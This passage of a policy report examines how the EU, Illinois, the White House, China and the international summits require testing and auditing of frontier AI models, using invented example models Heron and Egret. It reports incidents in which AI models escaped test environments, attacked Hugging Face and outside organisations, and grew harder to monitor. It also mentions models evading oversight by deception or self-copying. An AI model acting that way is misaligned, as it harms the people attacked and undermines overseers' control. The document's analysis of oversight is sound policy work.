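Any mandatory standard would also have to define how much failure is acceptable. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for every model, so a rule requiring perfect safeguards would block them all. Legislators would have to openly accept that approved models can sometimes help criminals, which would be politically difficult.

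LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

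## Laws and pledges that put the duty to test on developers

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable models and report serious incidents, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that do not. Britain lacks this kind of legal power over developers, and Congress is still debating it. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but they face no penalty if they break the promise.

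### Which models the EU law covers

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". In EU law, this means a risk of serious harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that comes from a model's most powerful capabilities and can spread through the products built on it. A wave of AI-assisted hacking would count, so the EU term is much broader than that of Bengio and colleagues, who use "systemic" for harms from widespread use.

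A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the Act also uses computing power as a proxy. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the legal text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*.

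A common way to estimate this total for a language model is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. Suppose the invented model Heron has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The total is about 4.8 × 10^25, which is almost five times the EU threshold but less than half the Illinois threshold, which Cooley (2026) gives as 10^26.

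This threshold, like any based on training compute, will become less useful as developers rely more on computing power when a model is run. The Act partly compensates by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act also covers open-weight models, which the unpublished American framework reportedly leaves out.

### Heron in Brussels

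The Act's original text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires Heron's developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of Heron crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The company can argue that a specific feature of Heron means it poses no systemic risk. If the argument fails, the Commission adds Heron to a public list, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

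The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the developer's main duties. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the current text. The company must evaluate Heron using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. It must also report any serious incident "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

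The Act does not specify how long to test or which dangerous skills to test for. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. Until the EU publishes a formal standard, a company can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties, but it must persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, so signing may bring some leniency.

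The developer can launch Heron without the Commission's approval. Suppose that three months after the launch, criminals use the model to break into several hospitals. The AI Office would probably start by demanding the company's test records. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand records as the first of three increasingly severe powers. The Commission can fine a company that sends incomplete or misleading answers.

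If the records do not show whether the developer met its duties, the AI Office can run its own tests on Heron after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

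The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers demand Heron's weights and source code, use of the servers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer may not impose limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. These rules probably entitle the Commission to a version of Heron with its filters switched off, which the British institute gets only if a company agrees.

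The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise the company could read the test questions and train its next model on them. With that logging off, the Commission would hold the only record of the test, and it would be wise to keep complete logs after the British incident in July, when agents attacked strangers during an evaluation.

If Heron does badly, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

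The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the breach has to be intentional or negligent, and failing to give testers access to a model is itself a breach. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

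These steps could take months, so the July regulation includes an emergency power. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. The Commission must therefore show more than the US Commerce Department did in June, when its letter to Anthropic gave no specific reason. But requiring evidence of a breach could leave a gap if a developer follows every rule and still releases a dangerous model. The Commission would then have to argue that failing to reduce the danger was itself a breach.

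### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The office's new powers should end some of the delays in getting access to models. The EU had waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

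On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their testing and reporting duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

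The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which it may need because it cannot rely on companies to report incidents in time. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

The Office's first big case covered that attack and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had reached from their own test environments. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recall as a last resort. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent information requests to both companies. It had found the documents they volunteered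 insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

In November, the Commission asked the companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

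More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the Office is publicly known to have used only its power to ask questions. That is slow, especially since the Commerce Department got two models switched off in a few hours. The slower pace has some benefits, because the companies know which law applies and the Commission will have evidence to defend any fines in court. But OpenAI released at least two more capable models while the Office was still asking about the old ones.

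### Models still in the laboratory

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The doubt arises because the models escaped from tests rather than from products on sale, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

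There is, however, a good argument that developers' duties under the Act begin before launch. The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, which would make little sense otherwise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

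The Commission's view seems more persuasive for a model that the developer later sells in Europe than for one it only uses internally. A developer could keep its most capable model for its own research, and the model might do serious damage without ever becoming a product. The Illinois law deals with this case more directly, since large developers must cover the risks of internal use in their published safety plans, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

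### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. Like earlier laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. All three states also require reports before new models go into use and reports on critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2026). California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Illinois shortens this to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

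These reports come from the company itself. If Heron's successor crossed the 10^26 threshold, its developer could publish a framework promising two weeks of hacking tests before every launch, then test for only two days. Neither California nor New York sends anyone to check that developers do the tests they promise. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year.

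The auditor must check whether the developer follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are important gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. According to Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results. If they get only the redacted version, as MS Law Group's account suggests, they may struggle to judge whether the developer removed trade secrets or embarrassing information.

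The main limitation is that the developer writes the framework. An auditor could catch a company that promised two weeks of testing and did two days, but would have much less basis for criticizing one that promised only "appropriate testing" and did the same. The duty to look for important gaps may help, but an auditor would need some outside idea of good practice to call two days a gap.

The penalties are also small. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that must be audited, whereas the EU could fine a company of similar size €15 million. A bad public report might cost a company more than the penalty if it put off customers or investors.

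Illinois delayed the audit duty until a year after most of the law takes effect. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The delay also gives Congress time to intervene. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would override state laws on frontier models, so the first audit may never happen.

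### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight in a White House accord on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

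The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. Because the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the one for agreeing these standards, auditors may have to let the companies define their job at first.

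A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The accord still has some force, because the White House can embarrass a company in public, and after the June restrictions developers have reason to stay on good terms with officials. But this pressure depends on who is president and what he wants, so a company that does the audit well may still not be protected, and a friendly company may not have to do one at all.

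| | EU evaluation | Illinois audit | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the tester | The Commission, which can use its own staff or appoint experts | The developer | The developer |
| Who decides that the tester is qualified | The Commission, using its own selection criteria | The developer, within the law's conditions on independence | The developer, as far as is publicly known |
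| What the tester may see | Whatever the evaluation needs, including weights and source code | Evidence on whether the developer follows its own framework | Probably whatever the contract allows |
| What can follow a failure | Orders to reduce risk or withdraw the model, and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No formal penalty |

### What private auditors can add

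Governments do not have enough testers. The AI Office's 36 evaluators would struggle to examine every new model from a dozen developers, let alone check how each company stores its weights and trains its staff. Companies can pay for private auditors without waiting for a government budget, and these auditors can offer salaries closer to those of the developers competing for the same staff. Some private organisations, such as SpecterOps, Irregular and METR, already have much of the skill needed.

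Auditors can also have more time than government testers, who usually get a few days or weeks with a nearly finished model. In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work inside the company for an extended period, with access like an employee's to models, staff and documents. They could watch how the company uses a model internally and check whether incidents reach the people who should know. For instance, an embedded evaluator might have asked Anthropic to search its old test runs months before the company did.

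### Who audits the auditors?

One objection is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which can affect the auditor's judgement even without a bribe. For example, an auditor may accept a weak explanation because it expects to work with the same people again.

Financial auditors have faced this conflict of interest for decades. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting and other work for the energy company Enron than from auditing its accounts. Enron collapsed the following year after an accounting fraud. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors, banned them from selling many other services to companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. Illinois' rule that auditors can't have a financial interest in the developer is a start, but the audit fee also gives them a reason to please the developer.

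Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, raises a related problem with the White House accord when she asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do the work. But she has a point, because without agreed qualifications, a developer can hire a firm that can check whether a policy document exists but has never tried to break into a system.

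Auditors also lack the secret knowledge needed to judge some of a model's answers about weapons, and governments will not share it with every auditor a company might hire. A private auditor could confirm that the developer ran a biological weapons test, kept the results and acted on them, but could not reliably tell whether the test included the right questions. Judging the questions should stay with government testers, who can already examine models in classified settings in the United States.

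The annual timetable is a fairly small problem because an Illinois auditor mainly checks how the company works. A yearly audit that had to test every model would miss whole generations, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But a company with a sound process in March will probably still have one in September, unless it has cut corners to compete with a rival. To catch that, the auditor would need to be able to return between audits.

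### Making auditors more independent

In November the AI Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, the subject of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether a regulator should grade evaluators, and whether individuals should rotate between companies and observe a cooling-off period. It also asks when a developer may delay or redact a report, and whether the report should then disclose what is missing and how much that affects the conclusions.

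Requiring reports to describe what was removed would take little effort, and it would solve part of the problem with redacted reports without exposing any secrets. If an Illinois report had to state that three pages on hacking tests were missing and that the auditor's conclusion depended on them, readers would at least know what to ask about.

Disqualifying every expert who recently had a contract with an AI provider would, however, exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, because few people know how to test frontier models and most of them have worked for the developers. The regulation instead requires the Commission to consider, when it appoints experts, whether they had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This seems right while the field is so small, but the Commission could become stricter as more evaluators enter it.

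In the open letter that Uuk describes, the civil society organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build its own capacity to check these claims, including figures for computing use and test results. Official checks would help even where private auditors do most of the work, because an auditor who knows that an official may repeat a tenth of the tests has a good reason to do all of them properly.

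Governments could also have a regulator choose the auditor, rather than the developer. The regulator could keep a list of approved firms, assign one to each developer and charge the developer for the work. The auditor would have little to gain by pleasing the developer, but it might want to please the regulator. That would be a concern in the United States, where critics already suspect officials of using AI policy against companies they dislike. Assigning auditors at random would make it harder for officials to use audits in this way.

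## China: government assessment before public release

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), examines chatbots before public release and can keep them offline until it is satisfied. The law in Britain, the EU and the United States does not routinely require such approval. But the Chinese assessment mostly checks what a chatbot says, especially about politics. It largely leaves out hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, the risks that British and American testers worry about most.

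### A filing that became an approval

The CAC and six other regulators issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous Bit Wise found from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 that this requirement in practice covers typical public chatbots and image generators.

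Article 17 does not require companies to file before launch. It uses the procedure from a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launching a service to submit their details. For generative AI, regulators added a second, much harder filing that involves tests before launch, and said very little about it publicly. One lawyer told Bit Wise that regulators had started the practice first and that formal law-making might follow.

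A company's duties depend on who controls the model. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina, a company needs the full filing if it runs its own model, or if it deploys or retrains an open-source one. An app that passes its users' questions to a model already on file usually needs only a simpler local registration.

Companies had completed 302 filings by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, they had completed 1,245 filings, almost 500 of them that year, and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Foreign companies can also complete filings.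 Apple completed one in November that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### One chatbot's route to launch

A Shanghai company that wants to launch its own model as a chatbot would work from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but its drafters wrote it to support the filing process. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, so the industry helped write the standard used to assess its own models.

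The company first checks its training data. It samples each source before collecting anything, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", which includes anything from incitement against the state to invasion of privacy. After filtering, an assessor checks at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of it.

The company then writes three banks of test questions, which it must update at least once a month.

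| What the test asks | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers free of the listed risks? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers are clean |
| Does it refuse what it should refuse? | 500 questions | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 questions | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |

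On the first test, people grade one sample of answers and software grades another, and the model has to score at least 90% on both. Egret could therefore give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass.

The third test makes the assessment harder because a company can't pass it by training Egret to refuse every question about politics. The test's question bank has to include questions on China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, and Egret has to answer nearly all of them. Answers that are subversive or harm the national image count against Egret in the first test.

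The company sends the authorities its own assessment, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords, among other documents. It also creates test accounts so that officials can question Egret themselves. They may require the company to retrain the model several times. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC uses outside agencies for this testing, but Bit Wise could not identify them. The lawyers also said the procedure kept changing, so it may be different for a company filing in 2026.

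No company formally fails the assessment. A company that does not satisfy the officials adjusts its model and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies gave up.

Once Egret is public, its company must prominently display the model's name and filing number. It must also have enough staff to monitor a service of that size and be ready to suspend users who keep entering prohibited material. Regulators appear to stay in contact with companies after launch, much as they do with social media platforms. Under the standard, the company need only repeat the safety assessment in-house after a major update, which is a light check given how much more capable Mythos Preview became between two versions.

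### Thirty-one risks, none of them hacking

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include subversion and separatism but also pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve concern business misconduct and people's rights, such as leaking trade secrets or defaming someone. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance. The first question bank must have at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others.

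The Chinese exam has no category for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A request for help with a bomb might count under terrorism or national security, but the test would show only whether Egret answered it. Nobody has to give Egret hacking tools and a week of computing time to see what it can do. The exam is in effect a safeguard evaluation, made up mostly of single questions, with no capability evaluation, so a model that could break into a hardened company network could still get full marks.

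The standard does include some computer security. Companies must check the model for hidden backdoors and watch for attempts to manipulate it through its inputs. These measures protect Egret from hackers but do little to reduce the harm it could cause to others.

Officials may ask about other dangers in their private tests, but all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the main concern. The companies' public record does not suggest much pressure to test for anything else. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* reports that DeepSeek released the weights of its v3.2 model without any documented safety testing, and that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, so other countries' rules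 also let developers neglect this work.

### Frontier risks in guidance and plans

Chinese officials discuss frontier risks mostly in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analysed the second version, released in September 2025. That version warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and advised developers to keep information about these weapons out of training data. To address loss of control, it suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click shutdown in extreme situations.

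Sheehan and Singer note that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control. This gives Beijing its own reason to take the risk seriously, whatever it thinks of Western arguments about AI safety.

The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It updated the list of risks and adjusted the countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

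Guidance of this kind can quickly become binding. Four months after the first framework, the committee drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. However, labels are much easier to standardise than tests for loss of control, and they also help officials police online content.

The committee has since set up an AI Safety Working Group, and a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a committee report that proposes eight standards for AI agents, including one on security testing. Binding rules have changed less. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI but adds no legal requirements,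 and official guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

Part of the difficulty is that the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, and those with authority often cannot evaluate a frontier model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds this gap in both China and the United States. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own strategy for reducing frontier risks, with results from its evaluations, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. But the laboratory does not decide which services may launch.

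On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. China has no unified AI law yet (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). The news site ifeng reported that Wang also wants companies to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To reduce the burden on them, he promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under looser rules.

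The present assessment starts when a company wants to offer a service to the public, so it can miss a dangerous model that the company uses only for its own research. Life-cycle standards could cover that model if they applied from training onwards. But the justice minister had already promised faster work on AI legislation in March, and the planning agency had promised it in July, so another announcement is weak evidence that a law is close.

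### Open weights and users abroad

The filing duty falls on whoever offers the service. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interface, such as a website or an API. A developer that only publishes its model's weights therefore seems to be exempt, but a company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China must file.

This arrangement works reasonably well for controlling what people in China read, since the state can deal with each chatbot separately. It works poorly for controlling a hacking tool, because a criminal who downloads the weights and runs them privately has no service to file with the government. The second framework acknowledged that open models could help criminals build malicious ones. It proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

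The rules protect people abroad even less. A Chinese company can launch overseas first while it waits for its filing at home, and Bit Wise suggested that some might do so. ifeng cites research by MIT and Hugging Face that put Chinese open models at 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the previous year, ahead of American ones at 15.8%. Much of the possible harm from these models would therefore fall on people abroad, whom the assessment was not meant to protect.

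Some of the censorship probably reaches users outside China. The standard applies its 90% pass mark to the model's own output, before any filter changes it, so developers have to train the model itself to give acceptable answers. If they publish the same version, users abroad get those political restrictions too, at least until someone retrains the model.

### What the industry's speed proves

China's AI companies have grown quickly under this system. The country's planning agency said in July that, in the first half of 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others released open models with around a trillion parameters and worldwide downloads of Chinese models passed 10 billion (TMTPost, *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*). This is good evidence that a compulsory check before release need not cripple an AI industry.

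China's experience is much weaker evidence about the checks that people in London or Washington have in mind. A company can write 3,000 questions and grade the answers fairly cheaply, while the British institute needed five months to build one hard cyber range. The best-known Chinese releases are also open-weight models, and the filing system does not appear to require approval before a developer publishes the weights. China's industry may be fast partly because developers can release their most important models without going through the check.

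Filing also burdens both the CAC and the companies. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering limiting the full process to high-risk models. In August 2024, the head of the CAC promised to make filing easier and cheaper. Nobody knows how much faster the companies would have grown without the filing requirement.

China also has an advantage that Britain lacks, because companies must satisfy the CAC to reach the Chinese public, and the market is too large for most Chinese developers to ignore.

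### Approval as control of speech

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that China's light registration requirement became a licensing regime once regulators began withholding approval, and that the government now has a veto over what AI products may say. He fears that an American review could develop the same way.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the Chinese system amounts to licensing. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' view that many companies only had to register, while Matt Sheehan thought regulators were treating registration more like a licence. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, which officials test before launch and can hold back.

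Loesel is right about the procedure. Chinese regulators turned a requirement to notify them after launch into a requirement to get their approval beforehand, and the wording of Article 17 would be the same in either case. Similarly, in June 2026, US officials restricted two companies' models days after an order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

But the Chinese system was designed to control content from the start. The 2022 rule was aimed at services that could shape public opinion, and the 2023 measures required generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes control of information as the government's top priority, with lighter duties before launch for other AI risks. If anything, China is now trying to add frontier safety to a system it built for censorship. Because censors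 did not take over an existing safety test, China's history provides little evidence about how likely a cyber test is to turn into a test of opinions.

An examiner's politics affect some tests more than others. They almost entirely determine whether an answer is judged to harm "the national image," but they have no bearing on whether a model broke into a simulated network. A law could limit reviewers to a short list of dangerous capabilities and forbid them to consider a model's opinions. Even then, officials could delay a company they disliked by asking for another test.

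Chinese companies can read which subjects the test questions cover and what score a model needs to pass, whereas American companies could not see their government's classified threshold. But Chinese companies don't receive a formal refusal, so a company that officials have told to keep adjusting its model has no decision to challenge in court. It also can't easily show whether the officials are worried about a danger or about an opinion the model expresses.

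## International summits and the network of testing institutes

Developers usually release a frontier model in many countries at once, so every government has an interest in how other governments test it. Since 2023, governments have discussed this at four summits, and nine countries and the European Union have formed a network of testing institutes. All the cooperation is voluntary. The scientific work has lasted better than most of the summit promises. But in September 2026, a request from the White House interrupted the network's closest partnership, between Britain and the United States.

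### Bletchley Park, 2023

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), representatives of the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing their own policies for dealing with them, but did not promise to test any particular model or to delay one that performed badly in tests.

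A smaller group discussed testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. China is not on the list. The governments accepted a growing responsibility for making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries" before and after release. They also planned to share the results with countries where people would use the models, if they could do so safely.

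This gave the leading role to the developer's home government, which for most frontier models was the US government. Other countries could expect to hear the results and kept their right to protect their own citizens, but the agreement did not entitle them to test an American model themselves.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) also summarises the summit's roundtables, including one on what national policymakers should do. Participants in that roundtable thought that regulation and innovation could support each other, for example through product safety laws. They wanted governments to build their own expertise, and noted that the role of the new safety institutes was still undecided. Licensing was on the agenda, but the summary contains no recommendation on it.

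Participants at a different roundtable, on what developers should do, called the companies' safety policies "just the baseline" and said other measures might be needed to make society more resilient once capable AI systems were widespread. This was the last point in a list otherwise about companies, and it didn't include a task for any government. Participants at a third roundtable, on AI's effects on society, came closer to practical advice. They wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy and liability apply to AI.

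People at Bletchley recognised that safer models might not be enough, but resilience was not among the international priorities for the following year, which were a shared understanding of the risks, coordinated research and testing, and a fair distribution of AI's benefits. Testing probably got more attention because it was easier to organise. A government can found an institute in a few months, while preparing hospitals, banks and power companies involves thousands of organisations.

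Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a roundtable at the summit on unexpected advances in AI, said that each country should have a safety institute and that the institutes should work together, according to IT Pro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. Governments later built such a network without China.

### The thresholds promised in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of the EU and the ten countries that had joined the Bletchley testing session said they wanted to create an international network to speed up the science of AI safety, and the network existed six months later. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) mentions sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together.

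The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a more ambitious promise to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe unless someone reduces them. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), their examples of what might count included a model that gives meaningful help to a non-state group trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, according to Access Partnership, a consultancy.

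Common thresholds would have made test results much more useful across borders. If the British institute found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the Japanese government would already know that this was serious enough to act on. But the governments had not agreed on thresholds by the next summit, and they have since set different ones. The American threshold is based on hacking ability, and the EU's mainly on the computing power used in training.

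In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), agreeing to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each company would say which risks it considered intolerable and, according to the UK government's announcement, would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The signatories included American, European, Korean and Emirati companies and one from China, Zhipu.ai.

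Many of the American companies published a framework by the deadline, but some other signatories did not. The Seoul commitment also leaves the most important judgement to the company. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after saying it could not rule out that the model posed the highest level of cyber risk on OpenAI's own scale. That does not necessarily break the commitment, which allows a release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. But OpenAI set the threshold and decided whether its safeguards were good enough, and no government had agreed to check its judgement.

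### Paris, New Delhi and what comes next

France called the third summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and safety was only one of its subjects. Participants came from over 100 countries, according to the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement applies only to civil uses of AI. Business Standard reported that 58 countries signed it, along with the EU and the African Union, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives the number of countries as 61, possibly because some signed late.

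The United States and Britain, the two countries with the most experience of testing frontier models, refused to sign the summit's main agreement, a statement that would not have committed them to any testing. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

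India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Almost 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which was voluntary and dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and economic growth. The United States could accept the declaration partly because it placed so few demands on developers.

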